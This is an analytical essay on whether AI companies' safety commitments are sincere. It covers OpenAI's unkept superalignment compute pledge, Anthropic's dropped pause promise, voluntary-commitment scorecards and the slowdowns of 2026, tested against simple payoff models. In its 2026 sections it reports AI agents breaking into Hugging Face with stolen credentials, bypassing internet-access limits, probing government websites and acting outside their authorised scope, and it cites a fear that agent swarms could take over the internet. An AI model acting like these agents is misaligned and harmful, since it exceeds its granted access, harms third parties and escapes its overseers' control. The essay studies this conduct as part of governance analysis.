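In the original example, slowing is worth −1 to the insincere laboratory. If announcing a slowdown earns it goodwill worth 0.5, a penalty of more than 0.5 for backing out will deter it from making the promise. If the goodwill is worth 2 and the penalty is more than 1, it will make the promise and keep it, because backing out would hurt it more than slowing. A sunk cost deters an insincere laboratory only if it exceeds the value of the goodwill. A sincere laboratory therefore needs an expense that would hurt an insincere one more. The obvious candidate is work that is useful only if the laboratory keeps its promise.

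### Preparing to keep a promise

Suppose some early work lowers a laboratory's payoff by 0.3 units at time 0 and raises its payoff from slowing down at time 1 by 0.8. An unbiased laboratory that means to slow down gains 0.5 by doing the work. The present-biased laboratory, with a β of 0.5, values the later gain at 0.4, so it does the work too. At time 1, it still drops the promise, because slowing down is worth −5.2 + 5 = −0.2 to it. The bluffer doesn't intend to slow down, so it expects no gain from the work and doesn't do it. Preparation before the due date is therefore one of the few observations that can distinguish present bias from insincerity.

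A lack of preparation is weaker evidence about sincerity, because the present-biased laboratory would also skip the work if it cost 0.5. Some preparation also has other uses, such as protecting models from theft, which a company has a business reason to do whatever it has promised.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

The best-documented test of a laboratory's sincerity concerns a promise to provide computing power, not to slow down, but the promise specified an amount and a team to use it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, a problem it called superalignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike called the share "not a small amount",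 according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI gave the team an ordinary allocation, which it reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. The team did publish one notable paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware.

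The wording let OpenAI interpret the promise in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether it meant 20 per cent in each of four years, 5 per cent in each, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A company that gave 2 per cent for three years could still match four years at 5 per cent by giving 14 per cent in the last year, but it would have to give 74 per cent to match four years at 20 per cent. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for the problem rather than to the team, and expected "many teams" to contribute, so it could have counted other teams' work.

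In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024). OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm, according to Holmes in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

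OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions about the 20 per cent. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him, agreed that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model, and described an approach that relied more on rigorous testing of current models than on theories about future ones. That sounds like a change in beliefs, and it may be good judgement about research. But managers had been refusing the team's requests for months by then, so it may also be a justification the company found afterwards.

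The missing definition suggests that OpenAI had no settled intention to hand over a fifth of its chips. A company that meant to do so would have had to decide what a fifth was before budgeting for it each quarter. None of this shows that OpenAI planned to break its word. Present bias could explain the refusals, since OpenAI needed each quarter's chips immediately and the benefit was years away. But a company that was sincerely procrastinating would have had a later date in mind, and nobody gave the team such a date.

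Some people at the company may have meant the promise while others did not. Five of the sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Another source said the shortage went back to the beginning. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Altman has since said that much traditional AI-safety thinking doesn't fit his "vibes", according to Tech Brew's summary of the *New Yorker* article. He answered the charge that his commitments shift by saying that he works in a field "where things change extremely quickly", The Decoder reports.

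Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and their accounts come mostly from the team's side. Still, they agree on the main point, and OpenAI did not dispute it.

### The safeguards Anthropic built

Anthropic does better on the preparation test, because it had built its level-3 protections by the time it released Claude Opus 4. Williams and Freund point out that Karnofsky stressed how much effort this took, though they give no figure for the expense. Anthropic also turned the protections on before establishing that the model needed them. A company that saw its policy as publicity could have waited, or argued that the tests were inconclusive.

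This is evidence that Anthropic meant its promise to build safeguards, which is not quite the same as its promise to pause without them. The preparation specific to a pause was managing its finances to allow for one, and Anthropic had dropped that commitment in October 2024. But a company that finishes its safeguards in time never has to pause. Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have managed the jailbreak defences without the policy, which suggests that in early 2025 its staff still treated the threat of a pause as real.

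The narrowing of the security standard eight days before it took effect is weak evidence against bluffing, because a bluffer has no reason to spend months building controls for a standard and then adjust its scope.

### Scoring the companies

Two companies are a small sample. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. Fifteen of the companies made them in 2023, and Apple did so in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. Two people independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6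 per cent, and the whole group settled the rest.

OpenAI came first with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 76.7 and Microsoft with 73.3. Apple came last with 13.3, and the average was 53.3. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 for the other companies.

The weakest area was protection of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score there as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The difference is due to Palantir, which has a score of zero in their text but full marks in their detailed table. Either way, at least ten companies had published nothing that earned a point.

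Companies scored highest on the promises that took the least effort to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they would presumably have done anyway to sell them. The average score for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2 per cent, but half the companies earned their points only because they made no models that generate either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government. An insincere company would also keep the easy promises, which is why Wang and colleagues want future commitments to show whether companies did anything they would not have done otherwise.

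The researchers scored what companies disclosed rather than what they did, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would score zero. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers left out leaks and press reports. OpenAI therefore received the point for advancing safety research in a year when it had reportedly given its best-known safety team far too few chips, although it did not receive the point for empowering its trust and safety staff. None of the eight commitments was a promise to slow down, and none carried a penalty for breaking it.

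The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are more relevant because they included a promise not to develop a model whose risks a company couldn't contain. OpenAI signed them on the day Kahn's article appeared, having just outlined ten safety commitments of its own, as Capelouto noted. As a first step, each company had to publish a framework with its thresholds by February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these frameworks. By March 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published one, and xAI's was only a draft.

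The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, also rated the content of the frameworks. It concluded that most signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had failed to meet some part of their promises. It found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic addressed serious dangers such as biological weapons and models acting on their own. These ratings depend on one organisation's reading of fairly loose promises. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the text of the commitments allowed the companies' approaches to "evolve in the future".

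Writing a framework is about the easiest preparation a company can make. The six companies that missed the deadline had not published, and perhaps had not chosen, the thresholds at which they would stop, so they can hardly have had a settled plan for stopping. Publishing a framework is only weak evidence that the other ten meant to keep their promises, because a company that was bluffing could easily publish one too.

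### How binding was Anthropic's pause?

The argument over Anthropic's promise to pause is mostly about whether the promise was conditional. Critics say the company presented it as binding and took credit for it. Anthropic's defenders reply that the policy was always open to revision and always contained a way out of the pause commitment. Karnofsky describes what the company gave up in 2026 as "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Williams and Freund report that others think the commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests.

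The wording supports the critics for the first year. In September 2023 Anthropic explicitly committed to a pause, and no ordinary competitor could have triggered the escape clause, so people were right to understand the promise as firm against competition. The company's defenders have a better case from October 2024, because the wider escape clause covered reckless rivals. But Anthropic put that clause in a footnote and left the headline promise in place.

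Williams and Freund take a middle position. They accept that the commitment was conditional in principle, but they think Anthropic gave the impression that it was binding and failed to correct people who took it that way. They were less troubled than others when Anthropic dropped the commitment, partly because they already thought it was unlikely to pause.

An observer can expect a company to break even a sincere promise, because its rivals will leave it little choice or because the pause will look too painful when the time comes. That expectation therefore isn't evidence of insincerity, but it does suggest that well-informed readers had discounted the promise before Anthropic dropped it, so the company lost less of their trust than if they had believed it.

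Other people had believed the promise, and their belief constrained Anthropic to some extent. Williams and Freund argue that releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic avoided that penalty by amending the policy first. When a company can rewrite its own promise, the promise binds it only to the extent that rewriting it would be embarrassing. A company that doubts it will keep such a promise therefore has good reason to withdraw it before having to act on it, whether the company is present-biased, under competitive pressure or insincere.

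Anthropic could have left the promise in place and used the escape clause later. Williams and Freund think this would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little to the overall risk even if they added a lot. They would rather a company admit its limits than retain commitments it won't follow. This is a reasonable defence of what Anthropic did in 2026, but it doesn't explain why the company let the misunderstanding last so long.

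They also suggest some easy ways Anthropic could have bound itself under the new policy. It could have promised minimum staffing or spending for its published safety goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of ability. A company can take steps like these largely regardless of what its rivals do. A company that had meant its original promise and wanted people to believe the next one would have had a strong reason to take them, although it might also have wanted to avoid another promise it would later regret.

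### What governments plan and what they do

European governments publish plans of this kind every year, so researchers can study many broken promises together. Under EU budget rules, each government submits forecasts of its budget balance and economic growth for the next few years. *Planning to cheat* (Beetsma, Giuliodori and Wierts, 2009) compared the plans with what the governments later did. An earlier version, *Budgeting versus implementing fiscal policy in the EU*, gives the averages for 14 countries, from plans made between 1998 and 2006. Each row of the table covers a single year's change in the budget balance, as planned one, two or three years ahead.

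| Plan made | Planned improvement (% of GDP) | Actual improvement (% of GDP) | Shortfall (% of GDP) | Growth below forecast (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year ahead | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Two years ahead | 0.24 | −0.11 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Three years ahead | 0.29 | −0.22 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Governments planned to improve their finances but on average let them get slightly worse. Most of the shortfall was in spending, which they planned to cut by 0.43 per cent of GDP in the coming year but cut by only 0.13 per cent.

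A shortfall could come from a bad forecast, since slow growth reduces tax revenue, or from a government that didn't carry out its plan. To separate the two, Beetsma and colleagues used only figures available at the time, so that later revisions would not count as surprises. They then estimated how much of each shortfall was associated with unexpectedly slow growth. Because budgets also affect growth, they relied partly on growth surprises in the other countries, which a government's own budget should hardly influence. One extra point of growth improved the balance, relative to the plan, by about 0.43 per cent of GDP, so the average growth error of 0.19 points accounts for roughly 0.08 of the one-year shortfall of 0.15. By the same calculation, growth errors account for only about a quarter of the spending overrun.

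Even the part that growth explains may reflect bad faith. Ministers who need to satisfy the EU and their own voters can forecast optimistic growth and blame bad luck later. The forecasts were too high on average at every horizon, and the error was larger for years further ahead.

Beetsma and colleagues also found that governments kept to more ambitious plans less closely. Each extra 1 per cent of GDP of planned improvement added about 0.3 per cent to the shortfall. It also added about half a per cent to the debt that the official deficit did not explain, which may reflect creative accounting. But countries with stronger national budget rules made more ambitious plans and kept to them better, so binding rules did not simply lead governments to promise less.

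The method needs a planned quantity, an outcome in the same units, a forecast of whatever might excuse a failure, and many repetitions (the one-year averages rest on 125 observations). Promises about AI rarely include even the first two. OpenAI's pledge comes closest: it promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured, and reportedly delivered 1 or 2 per cent. It couldn't blame a bad forecast of supply, though it may not have foreseen the demand from its products. Anthropic never planned a pause of any particular length, so there is no planned figure to compare with the outcome. The EU's AI Act had dates, and late technical standards are a possible excuse for missing them, as slow growth is in the original method, but a single postponement isn't enough to show how much of the delay they explain.

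Even with perfect data, the method could only separate bad forecasts from weak implementation, which could come from present bias or from a government that never meant to carry out its plan. Plans were more ambitious for more distant years, which offers a hint about the cause. The β-δ formula treats sacrifices due in two and three years alike, apart from ordinary discounting, so it gives governments no special reason to promise more for the later year. Beetsma and colleagues suggest that governments face few consequences for being overambitious about distant years, which no annual budget law covers. That explanation implies insincerity, although a cabinet whose members differ in patience could sincerely produce the same pattern.

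Plans made one year ahead accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation in what governments did, while plans made three years ahead accounted for about 10 per cent. Anthropic's promises were also less informative the further ahead they applied. It specified the level-3 safeguards and built them, but Williams and Freund note that it never clearly defined the level-4 standards that were to come next.

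## What the slowdowns of 2026 show

OpenAI and Anthropic had both loosened their promises, but they still slowed down in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused training more than once and shelved a model it had planned to release, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. These slowdowns are a rough test of the four explanations, because each implies something about when an actor will slow down as well as when it will back out of a commitment.

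### From July to November

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. METR later found that about 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had joined the attack during a cybersecurity test. By 18 September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had each disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests.

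OpenAI said on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. In late September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after disclosing that agents had bypassed limits on their internet access and probed American government websites. News broke on 28 September that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had meant to release in October. KTVU reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

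Four of Anthropic's models reached live outside systems during tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic then suspended certain cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Staff at AI companies had asked for something broader in their July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, and that governments then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first of these. Sam Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and also supported access for evaluators, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*.

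Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on 30 November. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would extend the training delay if necessary. Amodei wanted to slow AI development enough to get through a dangerous period safely, but he called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

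### What changed Amodei's mind

If actors update their beliefs, they should tighten their restrictions after bad news, and OpenAI did so repeatedly. It paused in August after the Hugging Face attack and again in September after further incidents, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Amodei also describes a change of belief. He wrote in September that slowing AI "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody had a good use for the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying how to control them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models had become an excellent source of evidence about what goes wrong, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

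Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went after targets nobody had given them and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

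If he is right, slowing had become more valuable, both because the danger was greater and nearer and because a slowdown would achieve more now that there was something to study. The second point reverses part of Anthropic's reasoning in February, when it dropped its pledge partly because a pause seemed likely to achieve little.

There is some outside evidence for the acceleration. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times, with around 80 per cent of the speed-up probably due to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR published its report in November, so it can't have prompted the September essay, but the findings make it less likely that Amodei was inventing a reason. Others can't easily assess the evidence because Anthropic redacted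 most of what METR found most informative.

The November delay fits the belief-updating explanation less well. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. That doesn't rule out belief updating. In September he had urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and Anthropic had since learned a good deal about its own defences. Mathur reports that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But without a particular piece of news behind the decision, outsiders have no event to compare its timing with.

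The delay was also meant largely to protect the new model's weights from theft, but neither of the two developments that changed Amodei's mind was a theft. The 14-day wait responds more directly to his worries because it slows the use of AI to build AI.

Even if laboratories slowed down exactly when bad news arrived, that would not distinguish changed beliefs from the other explanations. In the opening example, slowing was worth −1 to each of the four laboratories by the time it dropped its promise. Suppose a serious incident adds 3 units to the benefit of slowing, before any bias or competition reduces it.

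| Explanation for the earlier relaxation | Value of slowing before the incident | Value of slowing after it |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias (β = 0.5) | −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1 | −6 + 0.5 × 13 = +0.5 |
| Belief updating | −6 + 5 = −1 | −6 + 8 = +2 |
| Race pressure | −6 + half of 10 = −1 | −6 + half of 13 = +0.5 |
| Insincerity | −6 + 5 = −1 | −6 + 8 = +2 |

All four now slow down, even the one that was bluffing, because it too wants to avoid a lawsuit or an attack on its own systems. OpenAI's pauses are therefore good evidence that it responds to bad news about its models, but they don't help much in working out why it had loosened its rules the year before.

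### Slowing down while Google carried on

A company that cared only about competition would not delay on its own unless the delay helped it compete. Anthropic delayed while Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a partisan site, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google said the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If the delay was real and set Anthropic back as much as he suggests, the simplest version of the race explanation is wrong about Anthropic in late 2026.

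However, Google's releases of finished models are not directly comparable to Anthropic's delay in starting to train a new one. Anthropic also kept releasing finished models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google may have postponed a training run without announcing it, or started one early. A proper comparison would need both companies' training schedules.

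The slowdowns are also consistent with a less simple version of the race explanation. The race models predict that a leader has room for some caution, and Anthropic may have been in the lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz judged in the autumn that Anthropic clearly had the best available models again, at least for the moment.

Anthropic may also have been under less pressure from rivals than in February. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic's delay, and suspected that Chinese companies were falling behind because American ones had made it harder to copy a model by training on its answers. A laboratory that drops a slowdown because of competition should be more willing to slow down when a rival is delayed.

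Security work can also help a company compete. A company that cared only about staying ahead would still postpone training a model if it expected a competitor to steal the weights, because a six-week delay would hurt it much less than a rival getting the finished model.

Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, shows fairly clearly how far the company was willing to slow down. On Mowshowitz's reading, it would accept embedded evaluators on its own but expected any further pacing to cover the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not succeed in using AI to build better AI. Five weeks later it went a little further than that reading suggests and adopted the 14-day wait by itself. Two weeks is still a short delay for a company whose business plan depends on using AI to build better AI.

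On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that they were making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. They proposed requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going past each of a series of capability thresholds. They also wanted evolving limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become.

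OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. It decided to publish its own perplexity figures over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. That is a real concession, though perhaps not the most useful one for slowing a race. Rivals can learn from the figures how capable OpenAI's models are, which can make those rivals less careful, but they can't learn whether OpenAI has stopped training.

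### Fourteen days now, sixty to ninety by law

Present bias predicts little restraint now and more later. Anthropic chose a 14-day wait for itself, while Amodei asked Congress to require 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency extend the period substantially. On this reading, he was proposing a later wait at least four times as long as the one his company was prepared to accept now.

Suppose each day of waiting costs a laboratory 1 unit immediately. The benefit comes later and grows with the square root of the number of days, since the first days of studying a new model reveal the most. For a wait of n days, let the benefit be 2√(60n). An unbiased laboratory wants the value of

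2√(60n) − n

to be as large as possible, and chooses 60 days. A laboratory with a β of 0.5 would also choose 60 days for a future model. For a model that is ready today β halves only the benefit, so the laboratory maximises √(60n) − n and chooses 15 days.

That is very close to what Anthropic did, but an unbiased laboratory under race pressure would do the same. If its rivals' work undoes half the benefit of waiting alone, it too maximises √(60n) − n and chooses 15 days, but it wants 60 if a law makes everyone wait. Present bias and competition could therefore each produce the gap between the company's rule and the proposed law, so the gap doesn't help us choose between them.

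Amodei's simpler reason is that the 14 days are an experiment. A company that doesn't know how much a wait will disrupt its research might sensibly start with a short one. An insincere company might also recommend a demanding law that it didn't expect Congress to pass.

The best evidence against a strong present bias is that Anthropic accepted any immediate loss. How much it lost depends on the metric. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, to estimate how much each measure would delay two milestones.

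| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, they also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

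In the same model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. This delay made the headlines, but it may do far less than the 14-day rule will if Anthropic keeps to that rule.

A six-week delay could be expensive, because a model that starts training later will probably go on sale later. But a small effect on progress fits a company that is willing to give up a little now and finds it easier to recommend larger sacrifices for later. It also fits a company that honestly thinks a small sacrifice is enough. Lifland, who disagrees, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years,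 far longer than any American lead over China.

### Could anyone check?

If AI companies' commitments were insincere, their restraint should involve little sacrifice or be impossible for outsiders to verify. Tech Trenches makes the fullest case that both were true of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough to go ahead. The 14-day rule has the same problem, because Anthropic decides which work counts as exempt safety work and which as capabilities work, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check which jobs used the new model.

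Someone on StanislavKrym's thread asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the time and computing power on their later training stages anyway. Others replied that Anthropic would lose a lot of trust for very little gain if the delay were fake, and that an employee would probably expose it. Both replies are reasonable, but they are stronger evidence that Anthropic didn't invent the delay than that it didn't exaggerate it, because employees may disagree about when the run would otherwise have started.

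The company had something to gain from the announcement. In the second essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond similarly. He offers this as a reason to expect good practices to spread, but it would also give an insincere company a reason to announce them.

Tech Trenches finds the timing suspicious too. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, and the essay appeared 11 days later. The first essay appeared 10 days before the launch of Opus 5.5. But Anthropic had so many launches and financial events that autumn that such closeness isn't surprising. Every day from 12 September to 30 November fell within 17 days of the prospectus, the listing or one of the two model launches. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

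The share price is no better as evidence. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the essay, WPXI reports, which might suggest that investors saw no cost in the delay. But an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it. Investors could also read about the delay before the shares began trading.

They could do so because Anthropic had disclosed it in the prospectus. According to a syndicated report carried by NDTV, Anthropic said in the risk factors section that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to strengthen its protection against theft, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. The delay lasted "more than a month", according to the filing as quoted by Tech Trenches. Because a company risks legal liability for a false statement in a prospectus, even Tech Trenches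 accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

Most of the risk section warns about what might happen. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* mentions, for example, that new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate them and make them safe. A company loses little by adding another possible danger to a list that long. The statement about the delay, however, described something the company had already decided. It was also unwelcome news for investors, to whom Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate its caution. Mowshowitz thought the filing instead played down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

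Still, the prospectus supports a delay of more than a month, but not the original November date that the essay gives. It reportedly attributes the delay to protecting the weights and intellectual property, which any company would want to do for commercial reasons. The essay adds better alignment as a reason. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay, because it would be legally liable for false statements in the prospectus, but this doesn't show that it delayed for the public's sake.

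Anthropic's other measures are harder to explain as publicity. Mathur reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The second group is roughly 2 per cent of the company's 5,300 or so employees at the end of September, but probably a larger share of the people who can build frontier models. Anthropic is also holding back the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which outsiders can at least check by seeing whether those models go on sale.

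OpenAI's restraint was easier to see, because a model it had planned to release in October did not appear. But OpenAI had much less choice, because its agents had attacked another company and probed government websites. Even a firm with no interest in slowing down might have stopped to regain control. Anthropic says no incident forced its delay. If that is true, the delay reveals more about its willingness to slow down, but outsiders have to take more of Anthropic's account on trust.

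The two companies also made new promises on 30 November, and it would be hard to tell if they broke them. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Neither promise has a date or a measurable trigger, and each company will judge for itself whether the condition applies. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would realise he was wrong about safety and then stop. Altman called his proposed limits "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

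Critics who suspect a commercial motive point to the laws that Amodei wants. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that incumbents would write rules only they could afford and so keep competitors out, Freedom Bunker reports. The proposed law would cover only developers at or near the frontier, so it would not apply to most start-ups, but it would apply to a company trying to catch up with Anthropic. Amodei defends such laws on the grounds that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Anthropic also asks for credit for its own self-regulation, so this would be an odd thing for it to say if it were insincere, unless it expected the law to hurt its rivals more.

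### The decisions of 2023 to 2025

A company could have been bluffing in 2023 and sincerely frightened in 2026. Present bias could equally have led a company to discount a distant danger, then act quickly once the danger was on its own servers. The Hugging Face attack was bad enough to change how a company acted without changing its underlying motives or biases.

In the running example, the slowdown narrows the possibilities only slightly. If present bias is the only cause, a laboratory that drops its promise when the benefit of slowing is 10 must have a β below 0.6. If it then slows down after an incident raises the benefit to 13, its β must also be above 6/13, or about 0.46. Any β between 0.46 and 0.6 therefore fits both decisions. A β of 1 also fits if the laboratory's estimate of the benefit fell before it dropped the promise and rose again after the incident.

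Amodei's recollection that slowing made little sense in 2023 doesn't establish his company's motives either. In September of that year, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Someone who thought an immediate pause premature could have made that promise sincerely, or because they expected never to have to keep it. Amodei wrote the recollection three years later, while explaining why he now favoured slowing, so it is weaker evidence than anything he wrote at the time.

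The governments did not take part in this test. Lawmakers had agreed on the European postponement before they could learn anything from the Hugging Face attack, and Britain still had no AI bill to tighten.

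## Evidence that would separate the explanations

Almost any laboratory would slow down after a serious incident, so better evidence about motives would come from situations where the four explanations predict different behavior.

### Six observations

The table gives the predictions for a laboratory that has promised to slow down on a fixed date and has only one motive.

| What happens | Present bias | Belief updating | Race pressure | Insincerity |
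|---|---|---|---|---|
| The date nears without news | Postpones just before it | Keeps the plan | Keeps the plan | Drops the promise or empties it of content |
| Evidence of danger worsens | More likely to slow | More likely to slow | More likely to slow | Slows if the danger threatens the company itself |
| A rival verifiably slows | Little change | Little change | More likely to slow | Little change |
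| A rival surges ahead | Little change | Little change | Relaxes, perhaps long before the date | Relaxes and blames the rival |
| Someone offers a binding device for a distant date | Accepts | Accepts if the terms depend on evidence | Accepts if the terms also bind rivals | Refuses, or asks for a way out |
| There is time to prepare | Does early work that is cheap | Prepares until the news arrives | Prepares while it expects rivals to slow | Does only work that has other uses |

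A rival's slowdown is the best test for race pressure, because only a laboratory that was worried about rivals should respond to it. In a prisoner's dilemma, that laboratory would respond by racing harder, which is just as distinctive. If the rival slowed down because it had found something alarming, its decision would also be evidence of danger, so a slowdown forced by a power shortage or a court order would be a cleaner test. A rival's surge is less useful, since an insincere laboratory can use it as an excuse to relax its commitment.

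Preparation mainly helps to identify insincerity. Offering a laboratory several versions of a binding commitment can reveal more. A laboratory that refuses an unconditional commitment may fear misjudging the risk or slowing down alone, and the condition that gets it to accept shows which. One that refuses even a commitment that depends on both the evidence of risk and its rivals' conduct is probably insincere, or no longer thinks slowing down is worthwhile on any terms.

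Present bias and belief updating are the hardest pair to tell apart because they make similar predictions about worsening evidence, rivals and preparation. Only present bias predicts that a laboratory will relax its commitment as the date approaches without news. But in AI some news always arrives, and the laboratory can say afterwards that it was decisive. Refusing a binding device is also weaker evidence than the table suggests, because a present-biased laboratory that expects important news may refuse one to stay flexible. To separate the two explanations, someone has to establish beforehand which news would justify a change of plan.

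### Plans and forecasts recorded in advance

The most direct way to separate the explanations is for a laboratory to record a contingent plan, such as "if the evaluation shows X, we will do Y". If the evaluation shows X and the laboratory doesn't do Y, it cannot use X as its excuse, because the plan already accounted for X.

The plan also has to cover the other excuses for relaxing the commitment. If it depends on three yes-or-no questions (is the model dangerous, are the safeguards ready, have rivals slowed?), it must specify what the laboratory will do under each of the eight combinations of answers. Someone outside the laboratory must be able to check the conditions, and any change the laboratory makes to the plan must leave a record.

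Such a plan reveals present bias only if the test result is close to the threshold for slowing. Suppose slowing means a loss of 6 now and may prevent a later disaster with a loss of 100. A laboratory would plan to slow if a test showed that slowing would reduce the chance of disaster by more than 6 percentage points. With a β of 0.5, it would actually slow only for a reduction of more than 12 points, so only a result between 6 and 12 would expose the bias. With a bias as mild as Augenblick and colleagues measured for dull work, the range is so narrow that most test results would fall outside it.

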